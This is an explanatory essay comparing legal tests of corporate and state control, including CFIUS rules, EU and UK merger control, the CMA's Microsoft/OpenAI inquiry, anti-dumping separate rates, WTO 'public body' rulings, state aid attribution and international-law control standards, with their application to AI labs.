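Accountants sometimes consider a state's legal powers. American accounting rules also base consolidation on control, and in 2015 PepsiCo stopped consolidating its wholly owned subsidiaries in Venezuela. It concluded that currency restrictions and other conditions there had left it without control in the accounting sense. PepsiCo did not have to decide whether the Venezuelan government had gained that control.

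### Investment screening: from enemy companies to foreign buyers

Governments worried about foreign control of companies long before they had agencies to review it. Milhaupt and colleagues note that control has long been used to determine a company's nationality in wartime. The leading English case is *Daimler v. Continental Tyre* (1916). Continental Tyre was an English company, but its directors lived in Germany, and a German company and other residents of Germany held all its shares except one, which its secretary held. Soon after the First World War began, Continental Tyre sued the car maker Daimler for money owed for tyres, and Daimler argued that paying would mean trading with the enemy.

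The Court of Appeal held that a company formed in England was English, whoever owned it. The House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed that decision on the narrow formal ground that the secretary had no authority to bring the case. The decision is famous for Lord Parker's opinion, in which he said that an English company could take on an enemy character if the people actually controlling it lived in enemy territory or took instructions from the enemy. BAE's articles apply much the same idea to directors who habitually follow foreigners' instructions.

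The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. Its definition, in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, describes control as the power, "whether or not exercised", to determine, direct or decide important matters affecting a business. There is no minimum stake. A foreign investor can get that power through shares, board seats, a special share, a contract, an informal arrangement with others or "other means".

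The rule lists ten important matters, most of which correspond to one of the five decisions used for AI labs.

| Important matter | Closest decision |
|---|---|
| Closing, moving or substantially altering production or research facilities | What to build |
| Major spending, the budget, dividends, and new shares or debt | What to build |
| New business lines | What to build, and partly when to deploy |
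| Significant contracts | Whom to sell to |
| Policies on non-public technical information | What to publish |
| Appointing or dismissing senior managers | Whom to hire |
| Appointing or dismissing staff with access to sensitive technology | Whom to hire |
| Selling, leasing or pledging principal assets | Sale of the company, or whom to sell to if the asset is a model |
| Reorganisation, merger or dissolution | Sale of the company |
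| Changing the company's founding documents on any of these matters | Whichever decision the change concerns |

Deployment decisions fit the CFIUS list worst. An investor who could hold back a finished model might not affect any business line or contract on the list. The rule doesn't explicitly list that power, but CFIUS could probably still count it because the definition extends to "similarly important matters".

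The rule also lists six protections for minority investors that do not amount to control by themselves. A minority investor may block the sale or pledge of substantially all the company's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy. It may stop the company from making contracts with the majority investors or guaranteeing their debts. It may also buy new shares to keep its percentage stake, prevent changes to the rights of its own class of shares, and block changes to the founding documents on any of these points. CFIUS considers other protections case by case.

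In the rule's examples, control depends more on an investor's rights than on the size of its stake. A foreign fund that buys 7% of a company has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 9% has control if it can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. But an investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and only the standard protections does not have control, and neither does one with 20% that has irrevocably agreed to stay passive.

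Several parties can also control a business at once. In one example, a general partner with a 2% interest runs a fund, and two limited partners have 49% each. If each limited partner can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on other companies' boards, all three control the fund. By this reasoning, a state could control an AI lab while the lab's founders still controlled it.

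### What the tests share, and what they leave out

The investor described earlier has 9% of a company and a veto over the dismissal of its senior executives. CFIUS would say it has control, and on the Federal Reserve's scale it would be presumed to have control. In Delaware, the stake is far too small to give it control. Under IFRS 10, the veto might weaken someone else's claim to control, but would probably not give the investor control.

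Under all of these tests, control can depend on more than who owns most of the shares, though Delaware's legislature has limited what else its judges may consider. Blocking power counts in banking law and investment screening, and in accounting it can at least prevent a finding that another party has control. None of the tests counts ordinary investor protection as control, but they differ on what is ordinary. IFRS 10 gives approval of new shares as an example of a protective right, while CFIUS lists share issues among the important matters over which power can amount to control. CFIUS lets a minority investor block the sale of the whole business without treating that right alone as control, while the Federal Reserve counts a contractual right to restrict the sale of assets as a limit on the company's discretion.

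All four tests can miss a government's control over a company when it acts by law. The US government has vetoes at Lockheed Martin, but it has no votes there, which are what Delaware's definition counts, and no investment whose returns an accountant could link to its power. The Federal Reserve's scale does not limit a company's business with an investor that has under 5% of the votes, so even very large government orders would not count toward control. A contract term that requires a company to obey the law does not count as a restriction on its discretion either. CFIUS has the widest definition, and "other means" might cover a power to give orders by law, but CFIUS reviews foreign investors, not the American government.

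These tests have good reason to leave out the duty to obey the law. If that duty counted as control, every state would control every company on its territory, and the word would be useless for deciding whose accounts a company belongs in or who should supervise a bank. But leaving it out means the tests cannot distinguish a safety rule for a whole industry from an order restricting whom one company may sell to.

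A state can also change the facts that the tests measure. When Italy stripped Sinochem of its governance rights at Pirelli, anyone applying a control test the next day would have found a different controller. That result would have been correct about the shareholders, but it would not have shown that the government had just chosen between them.

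## How does competition law decide who controls a company, and when is it the state?

Competition authorities review mergers because two firms with the same controller have little reason to compete. They cannot study every purchase of shares, so they concentrate on deals that change who controls a company. Most review only deals between firms with large sales, so they also need a test of control to decide which other companies' sales to add to the buyer's. If the buyer belongs to a state, they have to decide how many of that state's other companies to include.

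### Decisive influence in the European Union

Article 3(2) of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* defines control as rights, contracts or any other means that "confer the possibility of exercising decisive influence" over a company. The Regulation covers only lasting changes of control because it is meant for deals that alter the structure of a market.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Regulation and explains how it interprets the test in its *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008). Under the Notice, a party can have control without ever using it, but it must really be able to use it. The Notice distinguishes sole control, where one party has decisive influence alone, from joint control, where two or more parties must agree. Sole control can also be negative, meaning that one shareholder can block strategic decisions but cannot impose its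 own.

Control of a company can change even when its shareholdings don't. Suppose three investors each own a third of a company and choose a third of its board, which decides everything by simple majority. Nobody controls the company, because any two investors can outvote the third and the pairs may change from one vote to the next. If the investors agree that the yearly budget needs all three votes, they have joint control. If they instead give only one investor a veto over the budget, that investor has negative sole control.

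This threshold is lower than the one in IFRS 10, where a veto does not give its holder control. The Commission reasons that whenever a company plans its strategy, it has to take into account a shareholder who can cause a deadlock.

### Which vetoes count

Vetoes over the budget, the business plan, major investments and the appointment of senior managers typically give joint control, and a single one may be enough, depending on its content. A veto over the business plan can be enough if the plan is detailed, but not if it only states general aims. A veto over investments counts for less if it applies only to extremely large ones, because it then looks more like ordinary protection for a minority investor.

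Protective rights do not count as control in competition law. They include vetoes over changes to the company's statutes, increases or cuts in its capital, its sale and its winding-up.

The Commission also considers vetoes that matter in a particular market. Its examples are vetoes over the choice of technology, where technology is a key feature of the business, and over new product lines in highly innovative markets. Both examples fit a frontier AI lab well. A right to reject the next model a lab wants to train could qualify as either kind of veto, and probably also as a veto over a major investment.

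The four main vetoes cover two of the five decisions used for AI labs: what to build and, for the top jobs, whom to hire. A veto over a detailed business plan would also cover deployment and sales. None of the vetoes clearly covers publication, so a state that could only stop a lab from publishing its research would probably not control it under EU merger law. The exception would be a lab whose commercial strategy centers on publishing, as it might for a company that releases its models' weights.

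### Control without a majority of the votes

A minority shareholder can have sole control if it is very likely to win the votes at shareholders' meetings. Suppose one investor has 39% of a company's votes and thousands of small investors have the rest. If holders of 70% of the votes usually turn up, the large investor casts 39 of every 70 votes, or about 56%, and wins even if everyone else opposes it. It keeps its majority as long as turnout stays below 78%.

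The Notice sets no minimum stake for this. The Commission looks at attendance in past years and at how the deal might change it. It also checks whether the remaining shares are widely spread, and whether any other large shareholder has ties to the first.

Contracts can also give control if they hand over a company's management and resources for a very long time. The Commission has accepted terms of eight years and of 10 to 15 years as long enough, but not three years.

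In exceptional cases, economic dependence can amount to control. The Notice gives the example of a very important long-term supply agreement, or credit from a supplier or customer, combined with "structural links" such as a shareholding. A government that buys most of a firm's output would therefore usually need a further tie to control it. The US Defense Department has such a tie to L3Harris's missile business because it is an investor as well as a customer, though this alone would not prove control.

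### When the power belongs to a state

Public bodies, including the state itself, can acquire control under the Regulation. Under the Notice, a state's powers to make and enforce laws are not control when it is "acting as a public authority rather than as a shareholder", provided that the powers are limited to protecting the public interest and have "neither the aim nor the effect" of letting the state exercise decisive influence over the company's activity.

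The word "neither" means that a power loses this exemption if it has either the aim or the effect. Suppose a parliament lets a safety agency approve a company's products, and the agency refuses every approval until the company rewrites its business plan. Parliament may have wanted only safety, but the effect is a veto over the business plan, one of the four vetoes that count. A wiring standard that every manufacturer must meet has no such effect, since each firm still makes its own plans.

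A power that loses the exemption does not automatically count as control. It must still meet the ordinary test, which requires a real possibility of decisive influence. A law meant to give the state control of a company, but too weak to do so, would fail that test, so a law's effect probably matters more than its aim. The Notice doesn't explain how to measure the effect, and the whole passage cites only one decision, a 1994 case about the Belgian gas company Distrigaz.

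### EDF, CGN and the Chinese state

Far more of the European Commission's work on states concerns companies they already own. In the best-known case, the French power company EDF and China General Nuclear Power Corporation (CGN) agreed in October 2015 to develop three nuclear plants in Britain. CGN was to take 33.5% of the company behind Hinkley Point C, 20% of Sizewell C's and 66.5% of Bradwell B's. The Commission concluded in *Case M.7850* (2016) that EDF and CGN would jointly control all three companies. At Hinkley Point, CGN's vetoes gave it decisive influence with only a third of the shares.

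Under the threshold at issue, the deal needed EU review only if at least two of the companies involved each had yearly EU sales above €250 million. CGN's own EU sales were smaller. But a central government body, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), owned 90% of CGN and also held many other companies. If CGN and those companies formed one unit, their sales counted toward CGN's total.

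The Regulation's preamble says that, for state companies, the unit to count is one with "an independent power of decision", however its capital is held. The Commission used two criteria from earlier cases. It considered whether the company sets its own strategy, business plan and budget, and whether the state could coordinate its commercial conduct with that of other state companies. (State-aid law has a different test, which is about the state's part in a particular decision.)

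EDF and CGN argued that CGN was independent. They cited a 2008 Chinese law that separates government bodies from enterprises and forbids intervention in the enterprises' legitimate business. SASAC had appointed seven of CGN's nine directors, but under CGN's articles it could remove them only for acting improperly or breaking the rules. CGN shared no directors with SASAC, and its confidentiality policy barred it from exchanging confidential information with other state companies.

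The Commission gave more weight to other parts of Chinese law. SASAC appointed and removed senior managers at state companies, assessed them every year and set their rewards and punishments. The companies had to submit annual investment plans to SASAC and report any project they added later. The 2008 law also gave the state, as owner, a part in "major decision making", which weakened the law's guarantee that the state would not intervene.

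As evidence of coordination, the Commission pointed to the China Nuclear Industry Alliance, which CGN, its rival CNNC and others had formed in January 2014. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, had described the alliance as directed by the government and designed to stop "unseemly competition in export markets". CGN and CNNC had also agreed in 2015 to set up a joint company to market a reactor they had developed together.

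The Commission concluded that CGN and the other Chinese state companies in the energy industry had no power of decision independent of SASAC, and that it should add their sales together. It needed sales figures from only one of them, the chemicals group ChemChina, which owned oil refineries and sold more than €250 million a year in the EU. The Commission then approved the deal. It did not decide whether companies owned by Chinese provinces belonged to the same unit.

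Lawyers who advise on such deals noticed the change at once. Law360's *Applying EU Merger Control To Chinese State-Owned Entities* (2016) called the decision a "significant departure" from earlier cases on Chinese state companies. Emch's *EU merger control complications for Chinese SOE transactions* (2016) warned that a deal might now need EU approval even if the Chinese buyer did little or no business in the EU. The law firm Gide (2016) added that the Commission might consider the activities of state companies not involved in a deal, which could complicate its competition analysis.

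Global Law Office (2020), a Chinese law firm, pointed out that the Commission could not leave the question open this time, because it would have had no authority over the deal if CGN were independent. The Commission was therefore deciding on the reach of its own powers, though that doesn't make its finding wrong.

The evidence has two weaknesses as a measure of control. First, it consists largely of what SASAC was allowed to do. The decision gives no example of SASAC rejecting a CGN plan or ordering a different one. The EU test doesn't require an example, since the possibility of influence is enough, but without one we learn little about how CGN actually made its decisions. Second, much of the evidence is not specific to energy. If the power to appoint managers and inspect investment plans removes a company's independence, then SASAC's companies in other industries should lack independence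 too. The Commission limited its finding to energy by relying on the signs of coordination there.

A finding of state control can also reduce what the Commission may review. Under the Notice, a merger of two companies owned by the same state is an internal reorganisation if they already belonged to one unit. If CGN bought CNNC, the reasoning in this case would suggest that control had not changed.

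### Three levels of control in the United Kingdom

British merger law has three levels of control, and a deal that moves a buyer to a higher level can count as a new merger. The table follows December 2025 guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

| Level | What the buyer can do | Typical share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence | Materially influence the company's commercial policy | More than 25%; less if other factors add to it, but rarely under 15% |
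| De facto control | Determine that policy without a majority stake | Under 50% of all votes, but often more than half of those cast |
| Controlling interest | Outvote all other shareholders | More than 50% |

The 25% figure comes from company law. Some major decisions in a British company need a special resolution, which a holder of more than 25% of the votes can generally block. The investor with 39% in the earlier example would clearly have material influence, and probably de facto control.

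Material influence can also come from board seats, loans or supply contracts. A supplier may have such influence if a company buys all or most of an important input from it, cannot easily get the input elsewhere, and could lose the supply by pursuing a policy the supplier dislikes. This dependence counts only if it lets the supplier influence strategic decisions. The CMA may also take into account that a company has become less willing to pursue certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor, even though contracts would show hardly any sign of this influence.

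The UK government has proposed narrowing the lowest level of control, material influence. It opened a consultation on 20 January 2026, partly to make the CMA's reach more predictable (Adams, Bonné and colleagues, 2026, *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime*). Bird & Bird's *UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime* describes a plan to limit in legislation what the CMA may consider when it assesses material influence. As with Delaware's 2025 reform, a shorter list of factors would be easier to apply but would miss more unusual cases.

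### Microsoft and OpenAI

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has already applied this test to an AI lab, though the possible controller was a company rather than a state. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI dismissed the lab's chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after Microsoft had backed him, OpenAI announced his return. On 8 December the CMA began to investigate whether Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had gained control of the lab.

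Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Too much time had passed for the CMA to review that step, so it could review the partnership only if Microsoft had since moved up to de facto control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) weighs three sources of influence: investment and governance, computing power, and rights over OpenAI's technology.

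Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI but had few formal rights over it. Its vetoes were mostly ordinary investor protections, and it no longer had the right to appoint a director, which it had held under the 2019 and 2021 agreements but never used. After the crisis it got a non-voting observer on the nonprofit's board, and gave that up in July 2024. The CMA nevertheless found cases in which Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence. That influence had limits by late 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, much of it from other investors, and arranged $4.4 billion of bank credit.

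Computing power mattered more. For years OpenAI had to get all of it from Microsoft, while its needs grew rapidly. The CMA concluded that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that it had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other cloud providers. In January 2025 the two companies loosened the arrangement, leaving Microsoft with a right of first refusal on new capacity. Computing that served OpenAI's models to outside software developers still had to stay with Microsoft. OpenAI could build capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training, and it announced the Stargate data centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX.

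Microsoft also had a licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and the two companies shared revenue from it. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a joint project with a firm whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the project did not go ahead. But OpenAI later made a deal with Apple and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers.

The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the November crisis. The board did not consult Microsoft before firing Altman and gave it less than an hour's notice. Microsoft then hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and the CMA thought he might not have returned without that help. But most of the staff had threatened to resign, and Altman and his executives did most of the negotiating with the board. Microsoft gave its views on the new directors only through Altman,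 and those views were not decisive. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it could not enforce its choice because employees could leave for Microsoft.

On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its commercial policy. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership. The EU had reached a similar conclusion. Margrethe Vestager, then its competition commissioner, said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

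TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported criticism that government pressure to favour growth had influenced the CMA, and noted that the decision came one day after the inquiry's official launch. The short gap is weak evidence of such influence, because the CMA had first invited comments 15 months earlier (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). A better objection is that the CMA judged the partnership as it stood in March 2025 and relied heavily on changes only six weeks old. It did not decide whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI before then.

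OpenAI's account also changed during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence. In September 2024 it described ways Microsoft could exert influence over five critical inputs, and within months the two companies had agreed on new terms. A company's statement about who controls it can depend on what it wants at the time, so the CMA was right to check internal documents.

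The case suggests that a supplier of computing power can restrict what a lab sells, and to whom, more easily than it can choose what the lab builds. Throughout, OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. On the scale used for states, Microsoft's control over OpenAI's computing supply looks closer to the power to delay than the power to command, and it weakened once OpenAI could turn to other suppliers. A government that controlled the supply of chips could have much more power over a lab, because it could restrict those other suppliers as well.

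### What OpenAI's 2025 restructuring changed

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California had obtained conditions on the change. Microsoft received about 27% of the company, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

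Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI's models for outside developers had to stay on Microsoft's cloud until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But OpenAI could now serve the US government's national security customers on any cloud.

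These changes probably reduced Microsoft's influence as a supplier and increased its influence as a shareholder. Its stake was above the British 25% line, but that line matters because a shareholder above it can block special resolutions, which Delaware companies do not have. The Foundation is a clearer case because EU law treats a minority shareholder that can appoint more than half of the board as having sole control. On that test, the Foundation controlled OpenAI with about a quarter of the shares.

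### The American filing test

The United States uses a much simpler definition for merger filings. Under the rules for the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, a party controls a company if it holds at least 50% of the votes or has a contractual right to name at least half of the directors. The OpenAI Foundation meets that test. The investor with 39% does not, even if few other shareholders attend the meetings. A veto over the budget does not count as control either, and neither does supplying something the company depends on.

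Despite this narrow definition, American authorities can review share purchases that don't give the buyer control. A large enough purchase of voting shares normally requires a filing, even if the buyer remains a small minority shareholder, and the government can challenge any share purchase that may substantially lessen competition. The definition of control mainly determines which companies count as part of the same buyer.

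American merger rules do not treat a government or its agencies as an "entity" that can head a corporate group, unless the body is itself a business, so two companies owned by the same state are normally separate buyers. Under these rules, CGN would not have had to add ChemChina's sales to its own, and nobody would have needed to study SASAC's powers.

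## When does the law treat a company's decision as the state's own?

Suppose a government owns 80% of a bank and chooses its board. One of the bank's credit officers checks a bakery's accounts, as a private lender would, and lends it £2 million at the market rate. The government controls the bank under most of the tests described so far, but nobody in the government chose to make the loan or knew about it. Then a minister telephones the bank's chairman and tells him to lend to a failing shipyard. The bank has the same owner in both cases, but only the shipyard loan looks like the minister's decision.

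Attribution is the legal term for treating a company's act as the state's own. An act can be attributed to a state that doesn't control the company, for example when a minister orders a private bank to lend to a shipyard. Legal systems differ on how strongly state control of a company counts as evidence that a particular decision was the state's, and on who has to prove that it was.

### Anti-dumping law and the separate rate

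A company dumps its goods when it sells them abroad below their fair value, which usually means below the price at home. The United States charges an extra duty on dumped goods. When the US Commerce Department classes a country as a non-market economy, as it does China, it presumes that the country's government controls every exporter there, and it gives them all the same duty rate. An exporter can get its own rate, called a separate rate, by proving that the government does not control its export business.

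The test grew out of two investigations of Chinese goods, *Sparklers* (1991) and *Silicon Carbide* (1994), which concerned an industrial abrasive. The Commerce Department's *Separate-Rates Practice and Application of Combination Rates in Antidumping Investigations* (2005) requires an exporter to show that it is independent of the state in law and in fact. To judge independence in law, officials look for licences without restrictive conditions and for legislation or other formal measures that decentralise control of companies. To judge independence in fact, they ask four questions.

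| Question about the exporter | Closest of the five decisions |
|---|---|
| Does a government authority set or approve its export prices? | Whom to sell to |
| Can it negotiate and sign its own contracts? | Whom to sell to |
| Does it choose its managers without the government? | Whom to hire, for the top jobs |
| Does it keep its export earnings and decide what to do with profits and losses? | None |

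This test is the closest thing in existing law to a checklist of the decisions a company has the right to make without the state. It focuses on decisions inside the individual firm and generally leaves out export licences, quotas and other border controls. But it was designed for goods such as sparklers, so none of its questions cover what a company researches or publishes.

### How ownership came to weigh more

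For years an exporter with a state shareholder could still pass the department's test. In 2006 the department gave a separate rate to AT&M, a group of Chinese companies that made diamond sawblades. AT&M's majority shareholder was CISRI, a research institute that belonged to SASAC, the Chinese state body that also owned most of CGN. The department had seen emails in which a manager negotiated prices with American customers, and it noted that only four of AT&M's nine directors represented CISRI.

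When American sawblade makers challenged the decision, the department argued that CISRI's legal form "insulated" it from the government. The judge in the Court of International Trade case *Advanced Technology & Materials Co., Ltd. v. United States* (2012) called this faulty logic and pointed to Chinese rules that let SASAC appoint and remove CISRI's managers. The department reconsidered under protest and this time found that CISRI had also nominated the other five directors, so AT&M had not chosen its managers independently.

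AT&M replied that General Motors and Apple don't choose their own managers either, because shareholders elect the board and the board appoints the managers. It added that nobody had shown that CISRI set the price of a single sawblade. In *Advanced Tech. & Materials Co., Ltd. v. United States* (2013), the Court of International Trade upheld the refusal because AT&M had to prove its independence and had failed to do so on one of the four questions. Justia's *Diamond Sawblades Manufacturers Coalition v. United States* (2017) recounts that AT&M's rate in a later review rose from 0.15% to 82.12% after the department withdrew the company's separate rate.

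AT&M's comparison with General Motors is a good one, and the evidence had the same weakness as in the CGN case, because it showed that the state could direct the company's sales but not that it had done so. American trade law treats the power to choose managers as enough. In *Pirelli Tyre Co., Ltd. v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit reasoned that control over the choice of managers can imply control over all significant management decisions, so the department need not trace that control to any particular export.

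In the decade after the sawblades case, the department came to treat a majority state stake as enough by itself for an exporter to fail the test, according to the Commerce Department's *Regulations Enhancing the Administration of the Antidumping and Countervailing Duty Trade Remedy* (2024). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rates for entities exporting merchandise from nonmarket economies in antidumping proceedings* has included that rule since January 2025. An exporter with a smaller state stake also fails if the state can veto its production, commercial and export decisions, or if the stake gives the state significant influence out of proportion to the stake's size. It also fails if officials or their relatives are among the managers or directors who can influence those decisions.

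In the Federal Circuit's *Guizhou Tyre Co., Ltd. v. United States* (2025), the tyre maker lost under the older test, although its state shareholder had only 25.2%. In 2012 that shareholder had enough of the votes at a meeting to effectively choose the board. In 2015 the other shareholders defeated a proposal it supported, but it immediately called another meeting and won the second vote. The department accepted that Guizhou set its own prices and signed its own contracts, but not that it chose its managers or used its profits independently. The evidence of control here is better than what the department had against AT&M, because it includes an occasion when the state shareholder overcame opposition.

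The burden of proof can decide a case without any such evidence. Jilin, a Chinese exporter of wood flooring, was one of 74 companies that got separate rates in an investigation that ended in 2011. In a later review it failed to prove its independence, and the department gave it the country-wide rate of 25.62%. When a lower court made the department calculate a rate from Jilin's own sales, the result was zero, meaning no dumping. The Federal Circuit reversed the lower court in *Jilin Forest Industry Jinqiao Flooring Group Co. v. United States* (2025), so Jilin faced the full duty anyway. Courts have justified the presumption by reasoning that exporters know most about their own ties to the state.

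Crouch (2025), in *The Great Power Competition*, calls the exporter's burden of proof nearly insurmountable in practice. That seems too strong for private companies, since all 74 exporters that applied on time in the original flooring investigation succeeded, but about right for a company with a large state shareholder. A refusal means that the exporter could not prove its independence, which is a much weaker finding than that the state made its decisions.

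### World Trade Organization law: what is a public body?

Countries can charge extra duties on subsidised imports. Under the World Trade Organization's subsidies agreement, they must first show that the help came from a government, a "public body", or a private body that a government "entrusts or directs" to provide it. If every state-owned company counts as a public body, any cheap sale by one could be a subsidy.

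The Commerce Department took roughly that view of Chinese companies that supplied steel, rubber and petrochemicals to exporters. It classed them as public bodies because the state owned most of their shares. China challenged this at the WTO in case DS379. The first-instance panel sided with the United States, defining a public body as any entity that a government controls. In March 2011 the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, reversed that ruling.

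The Appellate Body held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with "governmental authority". Majority ownership doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show that the government actually runs the company or has given it a governmental task. A statute doesn't have to assign the task expressly, because a long and systematic practice can be evidence that the company has it.

"Meaningful control" can be part of that evidence, but it doesn't remove the need to show governmental authority. The Appellate Body didn't define it precisely, but it described a case with many formal signs of control and proof that the government had used its control in a meaningful way. Board seats and a majority of the shares would be formal signs. If a ministry also regularly set the company's output to meet a national plan, an investigator could infer that the company was exercising governmental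 authority.

The department had an older list of five factors: ownership, government presence on the board, control over activities, pursuit of government policies, and creation by statute. In DS379 it asked only about ownership, and the Appellate Body held that it should have sought information on the other four. The burden here is therefore on the department, whereas in anti-dumping cases it is on the company.

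The Appellate Body did, however, uphold the department's finding that Chinese state-owned banks were public bodies, because it rested on more than shareholdings. The evidence included a Chinese law requiring banks to lend under the guidance of state industrial policy. In a 2019 ruling quoted by Third World Network, an advocacy group, the Appellate Body added that investigators need not link each transaction to a government function. Once they have shown that a bank is a public body, its loans count as the state's. That would include the loan to the bakery, although a loan at the market rate is not a subsidy because it gives the bakery no benefit.

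### The American objection

The United States argued that "public body" should mean any entity a government controls. Part of its argument, reproduced by WITA, a Washington trade association, relied on dictionary definitions. If "public" means belonging to the community, it reasoned, a company the community owns is public, and the community can make decisions for it. The United States also warned that a government could hide behind its shareholding and give orders in private. The Appellate Body replied that judges can't interpret a treaty on the assumption that governments will cheat, and that the words "entrusts or directs" already cover orders to private bodies.

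Argentina, Australia and Canada sided with the United States in supporting the panel's reading, while Saudi Arabia opposed it, according to the IELP Blog's *The Appellate Body and the Meaning of "Public Body"* (2011). Regulating for Globalization's *The Way the AB Has Approached WTO Case Law Is Not Helping* (2019) adds the argument that the treaty itself lists selling goods among the ways a public body can give a subsidy, and that an organisation that sells goods is normally a commercial business.

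This last argument is the strongest, because few steel mills exercise governmental authority in any ordinary sense. But the American reading has a drawback too, since it would treat a state company as part of the government even if it behaved exactly like its private rivals. The dispute continued after the case and was one of the grievances that led the United States to refuse to approve new members of the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

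### When a government works through a private company

A private company's help to an exporter counts as a subsidy only if a government "entrusts or directs" the company to give it. Hwang's *Entrusted or Directed Subsidies in WTO Disputes* describes how WTO judges first read those words narrowly, then loosened both the definition and the standard of evidence. In 2001 a panel required an explicit delegation or command. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled on the rescue of the South Korean chipmaker Hynix. The United States argued that Hynix's creditors had acted under government pressure.

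The Appellate Body held that a government entrusts a private body when it gives that body responsibility for a task, and directs the body when it exercises authority over it. Direction usually involves some form of threat or inducement. Encouraging banks to lend in a policy speech is not enough, and neither is general regulation that happens to result in a loan. Investigators may build their case from circumstantial evidence, which judges must weigh as a whole. For example, if a minister reminded a private bank that its licence was due for renewal and then mentioned a shipyard that wanted a loan, the minister could well have directed the bank to lend.

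### European state aid: involvement in the measure

European Union law restricts aid that member states give to companies. In the leading case on attribution, *Stardust Marine* (2002), subsidiaries of Crédit Lyonnais, a state-owned bank, had provided loans and other finance to a struggling pleasure-boat company. The European Commission concluded that the French state had given the aid, because it controlled the bank.

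The European Court of Justice annulled that decision. It agreed that a state company's money can count as state resources, since the state can direct how the company uses it. But the Court held that control of the company does not prove that the state used that power in a given case. The Commission also had to show that public authorities were involved in some way in adopting the particular measure.

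The Court did not insist on a written order. It recognised that outsiders would find it very hard to prove an instruction, because a state and its companies can deal with each other privately. The Commission may therefore infer involvement from indicators such as these:

- whether the company could have taken the decision without regard to the authorities' requirements, or had to follow government directives
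- whether it forms part of the structure of public administration
- what it does, and whether it competes with private firms on normal terms
- whether public law or ordinary company law governs it
- how closely the authorities supervise its management
- anything else that shows they were involved in the measure, or makes it unlikely that they were not, given its size, content and terms

Under these indicators, the bakery loan would almost certainly remain the bank's own act. A regulator might attribute the shipyard loan to the state even if the minister's call never came to light, because a very large loan on terms no private lender would offer needs some explanation. But apart from directives, the first five indicators mostly describe the company, so a regulator who relies on them too heavily ends up inferring the state's involvement from its control again.

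### International law: effective or overall control

International courts have had to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of armed groups it supports. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held that this support did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States, because that would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including its support for the rebels.

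The appeals chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal rejected that test in *Tadić* (1999). It held that "overall control" was enough for an organised armed group, meaning that the state finances or equips the group and also helps with the general planning of its military activity. Nobody has to prove that the state ordered a specific act because, the tribunal reasoned, a state that runs a hierarchy doesn't need to give every order itself. For individuals and unorganised groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions.

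In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), a case about the genocide at Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice kept the effective control test. It objected that the looser overall control test would stretch a state's responsibility too far beyond the state's own conduct. The Court found that Serbia had not directed the genocide but had breached its duty to prevent it. It left open whether overall control might suit the separate question the tribunal had faced of whether the war counted as international.

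The disagreement applies fairly directly to companies. Choosing a bank's board and approving its yearly plan resembles overall control, while telling it to make one loan is closer to effective control. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, takes the narrower approach in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. According to its commentary, a state company's conduct is not normally the state's, but it can be if the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership or control specifically to achieve a particular result.

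### American constitutional law: pressure and coercion

The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so someone who sues a private company under it usually has to show that the company's choice was really the government's. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), patients in New York nursing homes challenged decisions to move them to facilities that provided less care. The state licensed the homes, regulated them in detail and paid the medical bills of more than 90% of the patients. The Supreme Court still held that the transfers were private decisions, because they depended on the professional judgement of doctors and administrators.

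The Court explained that a state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power or gave "such significant encouragement" that the law must treat the decision as the state's. Government money and regulation did not meet that standard, even together. Ownership can also matter. In 1995 the Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government for free-speech purposes, because the government had created it by special law to serve public goals and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

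Two cases from 2024 concerned government pressure on private companies. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had begun restricting similar posts before much of the pressure and often used their own judgement. The users therefore could not trace particular removals to the government or show that the government was likely to cause more of them.

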